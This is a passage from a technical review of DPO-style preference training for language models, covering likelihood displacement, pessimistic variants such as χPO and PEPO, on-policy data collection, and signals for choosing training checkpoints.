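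A developer who can already tell refusals from compliance could drop the pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply. The CHES score would be more useful when no such categories are available, but Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering with it improves answers to ordinary requests.

### When a fall is harmless or even useful

Some loss of likelihood follows from how developers usually prepare the reference model. If they have trained it on the chosen responses, those responses resemble samples from it. The average of log(π/π₀) over the reference model's samples is −KL(π₀ ‖ π), the negative of the forward KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the policy lowers this average, whether the change is good or bad.

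The same reasoning applies when both responses in a pair are sampled from the reference model. If F is the forward KL divergence and M is the average margin on new pairs of this kind, the log-probability of the chosen responses changes by M/2 − F on average, and that of the rejected responses by −M/2 − F. The chosen responses therefore gain log-probability on average only when the margin is more than twice the divergence. With a margin of 10 nats and a divergence of 8, for example, the chosen responses lose 3 nats and the rejected ones lose 13.

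In the summarisation sweep, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of the average fall in the chosen responses' implicit reward. The win rate rose and then declined, much as it did against the usual KL divergence. They concluded that a fall in the chosen responses' likelihood is not necessarily a problem and is even necessary for improvement under the standard procedure. This fits the refusal experiment, where the problem was which responses became more likely.

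Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether keeping the chosen responses likely improves a model's answers. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chat models. Neither a higher likelihood for the chosen responses nor a wider gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses reliably improved the answers. The best models had intermediate values of both. A quadratic curve relating quality to likelihood had about 25 per cent less error than a straight line.

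Models that gave the chosen responses a lower likelihood wrote more varied text, which seemed to help with open-ended prompts up to a point. Models that gave them a higher likelihood did better on two sets of factual questions, so the best likelihood may depend on the task. The training settings and the number of steps changed along with the likelihood, so this comparison cannot isolate its effect. But the results of adding a supervised loss at several strengths were consistent with it. The added loss made little difference to quality when it barely changed the likelihood, and pushing the likelihood higher could make the answers worse.

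### Penalising the fall directly

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin if the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

−log σ(β · [m − λ · max(0, log(π₀(y⁺)/π(y⁺)))]).

The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model, the penalty is zero and the loss equals DPO's. Below that level, each nat of log-probability lost by the chosen response lowers the bracketed term by 1 + λ, while each nat lost by the rejected response raises it by only 1. With λ = 5, if the chosen response falls 10 nats below its reference log-probability and the rejected response falls 20 below its own, the bracketed term is −40, whereas DPO's margin would be 10.

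This penalises displacement but doesn't prevent it. In the same example, the bracketed term turns positive again once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by more than 60 nats, and the loss can still approach zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) accordingly says that DPO-Positive shares DPO's problem. Even so, models trained with DPO-Positive answered more questions correctly than those trained with DPO in Gopalan and colleagues' exam-question tests.

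Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead reduce the influence of the rejected response by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(β · log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − fβ · log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))).

A joint fall of 10 nats, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged, now raises the loss as much as losing 10(1 − f) nats of margin would, or 1 nat at f = 0.9. The chosen response's change in one step becomes proportional to ‖g⁺‖² − f · g⁺·g⁻, which is higher than under DPO whenever g⁺·g⁻ is positive, as it was for 71 per cent of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The drawback is that the margin grows more slowly, as the analysis predicts for 82 per cent of the pairs. When f was set above 1, at 1.05, Llama-3-8B soon wrote unreadable text.

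The benefits for the models' answers were modest. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.12 with f = 0.5, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.44 with f = 0.95. For Qwen2-7B, no fixed f scored higher than DPO's 6.88, although raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried sixteen such settings for each model, so the best scores are probably partly due to luck.

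With f = 0.95, DPO-Shift made the tokens of held-out chosen responses about four times as probable, on average, as DPO did. But Llama-3-8B scored slightly below DPO on MT-Bench at that setting and Qwen2-7B scored the same, so the large gain in likelihood did not visibly improve quality. DPO-Shift won direct comparisons with DPO when f was close to 1, but the judge saw the dataset's chosen response and also rated how closely each answer matched it, which favours a method that makes the chosen response more likely.

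### How hard to push down the rejected response

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, attribute displacement to how quickly rejected responses lose probability. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation of training into mere suppression of that response, and a dispersion of probability to unseen responses. The argument starts from the DPO loss, whose derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability is −π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) times its derivative with respect to the chosen response's. As the rejected response becomes rare, its derivative therefore becomes much larger in magnitude than the chosen response's.

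This overstates the imbalance, because a language model does not adjust probabilities directly. The derivatives of DPO's loss with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. Yan and colleagues argue that explicit reward models avoid the problem because their two derivatives are balanced, but the derivatives of DPO's loss with respect to its implicit rewards are balanced in the same way. There is a weaker imbalance, because the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores shrinks to zero as the response becomes nearly certain, but not as it becomes very rare. A chosen response that is already likely can therefore have a smaller gradient than the rejected one, and its probability may then fall.

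In a toy model, a three-layer network assigned probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four responses were used as chosen, four appeared only as rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it over hundreds of further training passes while the unseen responses gained. The effect was mild when both responses in a pair began with a high probability, as they would if the model had written them.

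Yan and colleagues then trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that earned full marks rose from 32.2 to 37.1 per cent when the model itself had written both responses in each pair, but fell to 26.8 per cent when both came from elsewhere. The source of the responses mattered much less in the 33-billion-parameter model, where the share rose from 44.5 per cent to 47.5 per cent with the model's own responses and to 46.6 per cent with responses from elsewhere.

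Razin and colleagues also used responses that the models had written themselves, but after training the models refused much less often. The results probably differ because the pairs were built differently. For the mathematics problems, GPT-4 chose the best and worst of eight attempts, and Yan and colleagues dropped problems on which the attempts were uniformly good or bad, so the two responses in a pair differed in how good the solution was. In most of the refusal pairs, either both responses refused or neither did.

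Yan and colleagues test a remedy called Flex-DPO, which uses a smaller β for the rejected response than for the chosen one. DPO-Shift makes the same adjustment, with f equal to the rejected response's β divided by the chosen response's. On a poem-writing task with β = 0.1 for the chosen response, performance stopped improving once the rejected response's β fell below 0.08 (f = 0.8). They suggest that training then becomes too similar to ordinary supervised learning and loses the benefit of comparing the two responses.

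Pushing down rejected responses may also help a model generalise. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the part of DPO's gradient that raises chosen responses from the part that lowers rejected ones. At each checkpoint, they measured whether each part moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and first tested it on new prompts of the same kind. On these prompts, most of the movement towards the final answers came from raising chosen responses, and lowering rejected ones had no clear effect in that direction.

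On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, which were not part of the training data, lowering the likelihood of rejected responses moved the model away from its final answers early in training and towards them later. Raising the likelihood of chosen responses had the opposite effect at each stage. A similar shift occurred in Qwen3-1.7B. Wang and colleagues obtained better results by varying how strongly training pushed down the rejected responses over time, whereas DPO-Positive and a fixed f in DPO-Shift apply the same rule throughout.

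## Responses the data barely cover: stronger regularisation, ensembles and new data

When DPO moves probability away from the responses in the preference pairs, the outcome depends on what the model produces instead, which the pairs don't label. A developer can make the policy avoid responses that the data barely cover, or collect labels for them. The first approach follows a principle that reinforcement-learning theorists call pessimism, under which a response's estimated value should be lower when the data provide less evidence about it.

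### How one rare response can capture the policy

Huang and colleagues measure how well the data cover a policy π with the coefficient

κ(π) = E[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The average is over responses drawn from π, and the definition assumes that the responses in the data were sampled from the reference model π₀. The reference model has κ = 1. A policy that always gives the same response has κ = 1/p, where p is that response's probability under the reference model.

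Suppose that for some prompt the reference model answers A 50 per cent of the time, B and C 0.5 per cent each, and D 49 per cent. Always answering A has a κ of 2, and always answering C has a κ of 200. Single-policy coverage is the κ of the one policy we hope to match. All-policy coverage is the largest κ of any policy the model could adopt, here 200. With n pairs, the possible error is roughly proportional to √(κ/n). To match the policy that always answers A, a method whose guarantee depends on all-policy coverage may therefore need 100 times as many pairs as one whose guarantee depends on single-policy coverage. The known guarantees for DPO depend on all-policy coverage.

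In an example from Huang and colleagues, the true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The model can express these rewards and one alternative, in which B and C swap rewards. With 100 pairs, there is a 13 per cent chance that neither B nor C appears, and then both reward functions fit the labels equally well. Even when one of them does appear, a couple of noisy labels provide little evidence about which function is correct.

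If training picks the wrong reward function, DPO at β = 0.1 multiplies C's probability by about 120, to 60 per cent. A's probability falls from 50 to 40 per cent, although nothing in the data is evidence against A. This is another case of likelihood displacement. The average true reward is 0.20, compared with 0.26 for the reference model and 0.50 for always answering A.

The proof assumes that training picks the wrong function. If it had picked the right one, DPO would have favoured B and earned 0.80, so DPO breaks even on average if both functions are equally likely to be picked. For a language model, the chance of a good outcome is probably less than half, because far more of the responses it almost never writes are bad than excellent.

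### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Suppose the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's own responses. Reweighting those responses by π/π₀ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the average error on the policy's responses is at most

√κ(π) · ε.

With ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.14 for always answering A and 1.4 for always answering C. For a response that the reference model gives once in a million samples, it is 100.

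The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. It is 5.3 nats for C and 13.8 nats for the one-in-a-million response, so the penalty for the rarer response is 2.6 times as large, while the possible error is 71 times as large. A β high enough to keep the policy away from very rare responses also suppresses improvements that the data support well.

In the four-response example, DPO can still do well if β is chosen carefully. At β = 0.22 it earns 0.42 even with the wrong reward function, and with β = 1/log n the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. To rule out this solution, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which one common response is only slightly better than the others. DPO needs a low β to exploit that small advantage, but a low β shifts the policy to the rare response on the first prompt. DPO then falls short of the well-covered policy by a fixed amount if β is low, and by at least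 about 1/log n if it is high. Going from 1,000 pairs to a million only halves 1/log n.

### χPO's changed link function

The χ² divergence is half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² under the reference model, which equals (κ − 1)/2. Penalising it therefore penalises κ, the quantity that limits the error. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, builds this penalty into a loss very similar to DPO's.

Write w for π(y)/π₀(y), and consider any penalty that averages a convex function f(w) over the reference model's responses. If every response keeps some probability, the best policy satisfies

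r(y) = β · f′(w) + a constant for the prompt.

For KL, f(w) = w log w, so f′(w) is log w plus a constant, which gives DPO's implicit reward. For χ², f(w) = ½(w − 1)² and f′(w) = w − 1. A χ² penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the formula fails, so χPO uses the sum of the two penalties. The implicit reward becomes βφ(w), where

φ(w) = w + log w,

and the loss on a pair is −log σ(β[φ(w⁺) − φ(w⁻)]), with the quantity inside σ clipped to a fixed range.

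Under χPO, w grows roughly in proportion to the reward for an unlikely response that looks good. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, χPO can make a response at most about 11 times as likely as before, up to a constant factor, while DPO's limit is about 22,000 times. In the four-response example, χPO with the same wrong reward function gives A 93 per cent of the probability and C only 3 per cent, for an average reward of 0.47.

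The extra term has little effect on responses that have become less likely. w is 148 when a response's log-probability is 5 nats above the reference, and 0.007 when it is 5 nats below. If the chosen and rejected responses have both fallen well below their starting probabilities, χPO's loss is almost the same as DPO's, so χPO can do little to reverse displacement that has already begun.

### What χPO guarantees

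Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's average reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most

√(κ/n) + βκ + 1/(βn),

where κ is the comparison policy's own coefficient. The second term is the cost of too much caution and the third is the cost of over-optimisation. The best β makes the total proportional to √(κ/n). Since nobody knows κ for the best policy in advance, a β chosen without it gives the weaker rate κ/√n.

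The omitted constants include a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 400 when R is 3. The proof also assumes that the reference model wrote the pairs, that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy can represent the penalised optimum. The last assumption excludes the failure that Gopalan and colleagues studied, in which the policy cannot express the reward.

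Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no such guarantee is possible. Huang and colleagues construct two sets of preferences and show that every algorithm must fail by a fixed amount on at least one of them, however many pairs it has, even though the data cover a best policy well. A best policy here is one that does best against its strongest opponent, as in Nash learning. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee for general preferences but requires broader coverage. Pessimism about rare responses therefore cannot fully make up for a wrong preference model.

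### χPO on summarisation

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR summaries, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
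| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is well within the standard errors of 1 to 2 points. χPO is less sensitive to poor settings, but its peak isn't clearly higher. It still over-optimises, losing 8 points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

DPO probably collapsed at β = 0.005 because predicting a label with 90 per cent confidence at that setting requires a margin of 440 nats. χPO requires a difference of 440 in φ, which the policy can achieve by making the chosen response about 6 nats more likely. The policy can therefore fit the labels without moving nearly as far, and the measured KL divergence was indeed much lower for χPO at the same β.

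Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, object to measuring drift by token probabilities, because sentences that share most of their wording can differ in meaning, and sentences worded differently can mean the same thing. Their method, GANPO, trains auxiliary networks to distinguish the policy's internal representations from the reference model's, and penalises the policy when they succeed. They report consistent gains on AlpacaEval 2 from adding GANPO to DPO-style losses. Unlike the χ² penalty, GANPO's penalty is not directly linked to how uncertain the reward is.

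### Adding a supervised loss

Zhihan Liu, Miao Lu and colleagues propose a different way to build in pessimism in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024). For each policy, they consider the reward function that makes it look worst relative to the reference model while still fitting the labels reasonably well, and they seek the policy whose worst case is best. This is hard to compute for a language model, so they reverse the order, finding the best policy for each reward function first and then minimising over reward functions.

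The reversed problem has a simple form. For a given r, the best policy's advantage over the reference model, after the KL penalty, is β log Z − E₀[r], where E₀ averages over the reference model's responses. Because r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z, this equals −β · E₀[log(π/π₀)]. Up to a constant, the quantity to minimise is then

DPO loss − αβ · E₀[log π(y)],

where α sets the strength of the pessimism. The second term is an ordinary supervised loss that keeps the reference model's responses likely. In practice the supervised examples are often the chosen responses.

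The original worst-case method has a guarantee based on single-policy coverage. This guarantee applies to the supervised version only if reversing the order leaves the answer unchanged. The proof that it does requires the set of possible reward functions to be convex, meaning that if the model can express two reward functions, it can also express every weighted average of them. A model whose rewards are linear in fixed features meets this condition, but a neural network generally does not.

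Huang and colleagues' example shows that the condition matters. B and C are equally likely under the reference model, so the supervised term is the same for both reward functions and cannot help to choose between them. If the model could also represent their average, in which A, B and C all have a reward of 0.5, the supervised term would favour it. The policy would then answer A 97 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and earn a reward of almost 0.50.

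The objection shows that the guarantee doesn't hold in general, but the supervised loss may still work in practice. A large network can express far more than two reward functions, including many close to averages of others. Experiments must determine whether that is enough for the loss to work well, and the direct comparisons so far favour other methods.

### An ensemble that requires agreement

Both χPO and the supervised loss measure how well the data cover a response by its probability under the reference model or another known policy. In many datasets, these probabilities do not reflect how the responses were generated. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from several models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) instead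 measures uncertainty by disagreement between models.

PEPO splits the preference pairs into L disjoint sets and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any ensemble member gives it, after a correction that puts the members on a common scale. Suppose, ignoring that correction, that one member gives three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40. The minima are 0.55, 0.05 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.79, 0.07 and 0.14, so a response that only one member favours gains little.

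PEPO uses rejection sampling because rescaling the probabilities over all possible texts is infeasible. It draws a response from one member of the ensemble and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability given by the member that drew it. In the example, it accepts 70 per cent of draws. It needs more draws when the members disagree more.

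Barla and colleagues give a guarantee that relies on single-policy coverage and doesn't require knowing who wrote the responses. It applies only to tabular policies, and its error bound grows with the number of possible responses. The guarantee also requires an impractically large ensemble. For one prompt, three responses and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 19 members, while the experiments used two to four.

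One step of the proof needs correction because it assumes that each member's margins can match its recorded win rates, adjusted for caution, on every pair of responses independently. When the data include all the comparisons among three or more responses, a policy can do this only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle, and sampling noise alone prevents that.

### PEPO's win rates

In the main experiments, Barla and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train small adapters on a shared base model. For each of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared each method's answer with the starting model's. The table gives each method's win rate (%) at its best epoch.

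| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points reflect only variation between prompts, because each result comes from a single training seed. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when the ensemble had enough members (three for Llama, two for the 7-billion-parameter models). Larger ensembles made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each member had less data.

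Some of this stability may not come from pessimism. With L members, each sees only 1/L of the data per epoch, so three epochs with three members give each member as many updates as one epoch of DPO. Combining models can also help by averaging out their errors. Barla and colleagues tried a variant that scores a response by the members' average probability minus η times their standard deviation. In their theory, η should be √(L − 1), which is at least 1, but 0.1 worked better, which makes the score close to a plain average. A comparison with an ordinary averaged ensemble would help separate the effect of pessimism from that of averaging.

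### When the reference model did not write the data

A three-response test isolates the case PEPO was designed for. The second response is best, with an average reward of 1.5 compared with 1 for the other two. It makes up 93 per cent of the responses in the data, compared with 4 per cent for the first and 3 per cent for the third.

When the reference model has these probabilities, both χPO and PEPO do better than DPO. Barla and colleagues changed the reference model so that it gives the third response 99.95 per cent of the time and the others 0.025 per cent each. The data still cover the best response very well, but its κ, calculated from the new reference model, is 4,000, so χPO treats the high estimate for this response as unreliable and chooses a worse one.

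χPO's closed-form solution shows how strong the effect is. The test used β = 0.001. Even if χPO knew the average rewards exactly, a reward advantage of 0.5 would let w for the best response rise to only about 495, and 495 × 0.00025 is 12 per cent. The policy would still give the third response almost 88 per cent of the time. A β ten times lower would remove this obstacle, but would also weaken the protection against real errors.

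DPO fails in the same test for a different reason. The dataset has too few comparisons of the first and third responses for DPO to estimate their rewards well, and at such a low β, DPO concentrates its probability on whichever response has the highest estimated reward. PEPO succeeds once the dataset is large enough, because its ensemble members give similar estimates for the response that appears most often in their training data.

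### The cost of generating answers

Rejection sampling becomes very slow as training continues, because the ensemble members grow more confident and agree less. On AlpacaEval 2, Barla and colleagues needed about 80 hours on one A100 GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model, and often reached the limit of about 16 attempts per answer. The variant that uses the average and standard deviation took about 4 hours.

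The main results use an approximation that takes the lowest probability any ensemble member gives each token, then rescales over the vocabulary. This took about 1.25 hours on the same hardware, including judging. It is still slower than a single DPO model because every member must process each token, but the members share most of their weights and so need little extra memory.

Training PEPO takes about as much total computation as DPO, and it runs in parallel. With four members on four processors, an epoch took 0.90 hours instead of 3.61. But PEPO does not produce a single set of weights, so a developer cannot simply continue training from its result.

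### Distilling an explicit reward model

Another way to limit false certainty is to keep a separate reward model but drop the reinforcement learning. Fisch and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as reward-model distillation. For each pair, the reward model estimates the difference Δ between the two responses' rewards, and the policy minimises

(βm − Δ)².

If Δ is 2 and β is 0.1, the target margin is 20 nats, and exceeding it increases the loss. IPO also has a finite target, but it uses the same one for every pair. Distillation sets a small target when the responses are nearly equal and a large one when they are clearly unequal. Distillation also passes on the reward model's mistakes, so pessimism requires an addition such as an ensemble of reward models.

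*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines numerical ratings with the preference labels. One of its losses, ML-RDPO, adds the distillation loss to DPO's. Another, RDPO, replaces βm in the DPO loss with βm − (β/β₁)Δ, where a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. When the ratings are accurate, the paper's guarantees avoid the factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

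Averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training with either loss gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard than DPO, IPO, SimPO or distillation alone. The reason the labels help is less clear. In UltraFeedback, the label records which response GPT-4 rated higher, so it adds no information to the rating difference. Any advantage over distillation on such data would have to come from the shape of the loss.

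### Collecting pairs from the model being trained

New labels can correct the overestimate of a response's reward, not just make the policy avoid that response. If the new pairs are drawn from the policy, more of the labels go to responses it has wrongly made likely. In the four-response example, only one in 200 of the original pairs compares A with C, but after DPO has raised C to 60 per cent, nearly half of the pairs drawn from the policy compare them. A's true reward is higher by 0.5, so labels favour A 62 per cent of the time, and about 25 such comparisons would typically put the odds at 20 to 1 against the mistaken reward function.

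Collecting fresh pairs works only if the labels are sound and the policy can express the correction. Shi and colleagues (2025) showed that fresh pairs can leave a limited policy stuck at the reference model. Yan and colleagues (2025) found that self-written pairs helped their smaller mathematics model. The model wrote those pairs before preference training, so they matched its starting point but not the policy as it changed.

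Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, give a clear example of probability shifting to responses outside the data. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into a pair of loudspeaker settings, written as two numbers in brackets. The reward for each setting came from about 90,000 user judgements.

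One study compared offline DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. At low β, the DPO models stopped following the required format, whereas the GRPO models followed it in every answer, even without a KL penalty. DPO's rejected responses included malformed answers from the starting model, but as the policy changed during training, it could produce new kinds that no pair penalised. GRPO gave every malformed answer the lowest possible reward as soon as the policy produced it.

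Besides using a different source of data, GRPO received numerical rewards and an explicit penalty for bad format, while DPO had only pairs. The comparison shows that feedback on the policy's current mistakes is useful, but not how much online DPO would have gained. The best results came from GRPO followed by DPO on pairs sampled from the GRPO model. Stylianou and colleagues added the best-rated settings to these pairs when the model had not found them.

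Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026), in *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, gave online and offline DPO the same number of labels for Boltz-2, a model that predicts protein structures. Both versions used a scoring program as the annotator and could call it N times. The offline version generated all N structures at the start. The online version spread them across epochs and generated each batch from the current model.

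For the protein calmodulin, online DPO with 1,000 scores produced structures with an average similarity to the true one of about 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Generating 1,000 structures and keeping the best 100 gave about 0.60. With 100 scores or fewer, online DPO was no better than this selection method, so on-policy training helped only when many scores were available.

The online version also resets the reference model to the current policy at every epoch, which loosens the KL penalty. If each of E rounds reached its optimum for the same reward, the initial reference probabilities would be multiplied by exp(E · r/β), the same as in one round at β/E. A difference between the online and offline versions can therefore come from weaker regularisation as well as fresher data.

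### Does a high β make later training worse?

Developers often continue with online training after DPO. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this is less safe when the model has stayed close to its reference during DPO. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then optimised each version against the average score of three small reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. They measured reward hacking by adding up, over the run, how far the reward models' score rose relative to true accuracy. The total was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

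Three runs are very little evidence. A rank correlation across them cannot reach the paper's stated significance of p < 0.05, because three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The runs also differed in more than their starting points, since the online stage used a KL penalty proportional to the same β.

The proposed mechanism is that a high β makes the policy's outputs less varied, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. In DPO's closed-form solution, however, a higher β usually makes outputs more varied. For example, with two responses, a uniform reference model and a reward difference of 1, the better response has a probability of 99.995 per cent at β = 0.1 and 73 per cent at β = 1. The paper's proposition is that entropy, a measure of this variety, falls as β rises, but the conclusion of its proof sketch is that entropy does not fall. The measured entropies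 were nearly identical, at 0.81 to 0.82.

The measure may also distort the comparison. It divides accuracy by the sum of the starting accuracy and a constant of about one ten-millionth. The gap in the lowest-β run reached −3 million, which would happen if the first batch had no correct answers and a later batch had about 36 per cent correct. Since the total counts only positive gaps, no step with a correct answer would then add to that run's score, and the lowest β would look safest for that reason alone.

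## Detecting over-optimisation and deciding when to stop training

A DPO run can save many checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages of training. If quality rises and then falls, the developer has to pick a good checkpoint without knowing the true quality of any. Some signals, such as the validation loss, can be computed from held-out preference pairs with little extra computation. Others require the model to write new answers. The most direct of these, the win rate on held-out prompts, also requires a judge to compare the answers.

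### Validation loss

Rafailov and colleagues compared each checkpoint's loss with its win rate in the summarisation sweep. They found little or no relation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models both fit the preference pairs better and wrote better summaries, and it disappeared within any one model size. In pretraining and instruction tuning, by contrast, a lower loss usually means a better model.

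This result arises partly because the comparison pools runs with seven values of β, and losses at different values of β are not directly comparable. A win rate that rises and then falls also correlates weakly with anything that changes steadily during training. The sweep is therefore good evidence against comparing different runs by their loss, but weaker evidence about how to choose a checkpoint within one run.

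In their experiments with PEPO, an ensemble of DPO-style models, Barla and colleagues also trained ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback for several epochs with β = 0.1 and judged the model's answers after each epoch. The win rate peaked within the first few epochs, but not at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Checkpoints with higher losses tended to have better win rates.

The held-out loss can rise even as answers improve, because it also increases when the model becomes overconfident. Suppose the implicit reward ranks 70 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, and βm has the same absolute value for every pair. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when that value is 0.85. If further training triples every margin, the ranking of each pair stays the same but the loss rises to 0.84, above the 0.69 of an untrained model.

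Tripling every log-ratio and renormalising gives the policy that DPO's closed-form solution would produce at a third of β. If the implicit reward is accurate, this policy has a higher average reward. It is also further from the reference model, but win rate does not penalise that distance. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can therefore come before the one with the highest win rate, even when the implicit reward is accurate. This may explain the pattern in the PEPO experiments, although Barla and colleagues do not test it.

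Earlier studies often relied on validation loss. Whenever *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* analysed only one checkpoint, it used the one with the lowest loss. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) trained DPO for up to three epochs and evaluated it every half epoch. Loss and ranking accuracy were best at the end of the first epoch, but validation reward was slightly higher after half an epoch.

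### Ranking accuracy

The accuracy of the implicit reward is the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that this accuracy tracked win rate no better than the loss did. Accuracy ignores the size of the margins, so it can stay constant while they triple. It can also rise well above 50 per cent after a few small updates, before the model's answers have noticeably changed.

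A model can rank answers almost perfectly without being able to write a correct one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a graph. Only the chosen route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, but the model never generated a correct cycle for any graph in the training or test set.

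This is possible because ranking depends on relative changes in probability. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a constant factor. For a margin of 1 nat, the factor is e, or about 2.7. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model may still need hundreds of millions of attempts.

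Implicit rewards can also fail when the wording changes. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing with it. The implicit rewards ranked all the original response pairs correctly but only about 2 per cent of the paraphrased pairs. Explicit reward models trained from the same starting models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly.

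To see why, suppose each response is a single token and training changes only the token vectors, leaving the prompt's hidden vector h fixed. A DPO step then adds a multiple of h to the chosen token's vector and subtracts the same amount from the rejected token's. All other token vectors stay the same, so the margin between two tokens that never appear in the data remains exactly zero. An explicit reward model instead scores the hidden vector of the whole response, so it can generalise to new words with similar meanings.

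With longer responses, the implicit reward can move in the wrong direction. Raising the probability of the chosen response's tokens can lower the probability of other tokens that fit the same contexts, including those in a paraphrase. This would explain an accuracy far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The gap was smaller on ordinary chat data. After training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards ranked 64.6 per cent of held-out pairs correctly and explicit rewards 75.2 per cent, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, accuracy fell to 60.2 per cent for implicit rewards and 66.5 per cent for explicit ones. On mathematics and code, however, implicit rewards were more accurate, at 72.0 per cent compared with 62.1 per cent.

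Studies disagree about whether implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit rewards on held-out pairs from the training dataset. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found that they were, for three model sizes and four random seeds on TL;DR. But Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found the two about equally accurate on such pairs. Implicit rewards were less accurate only on data that differed from the training dataset, where the gap was 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most.

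In one test, Lin and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts but took the responses from a new source. Training causes a similar shift, because the policy's responses become less and less like those in the dataset. Accuracy on held-out pairs can therefore overstate how well the implicit reward ranks the policy's current responses.

Lin and colleagues also used each kind of reward to label new pairs for two more rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 10.1 to 13.9 per cent with explicit rewards and to 11.1 per cent with implicit ones.

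### Signals from the model's own answers

Averaging log(π/π₀) over answers sampled from the policy estimates the KL divergence without a judge. The estimate includes drift towards responses that no preference pair contains, but it does not distinguish useful drift from harmful drift. The KL value at which quality peaks depends on the model, the data and the loss, so a value from an earlier run is a useful warning level only for a similar run.

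The average implicit reward of the policy's own answers equals β times the KL divergence, so monitoring it adds no information beyond the KL divergence. It rises as the policy drifts, even if the answers get worse.

The likelihood of the chosen responses is easier to compute, but it often falls in successful runs too, and a fall does not show which responses became more likely. The CHES score can be used to identify risky pairs before training, but not to decide when to stop.

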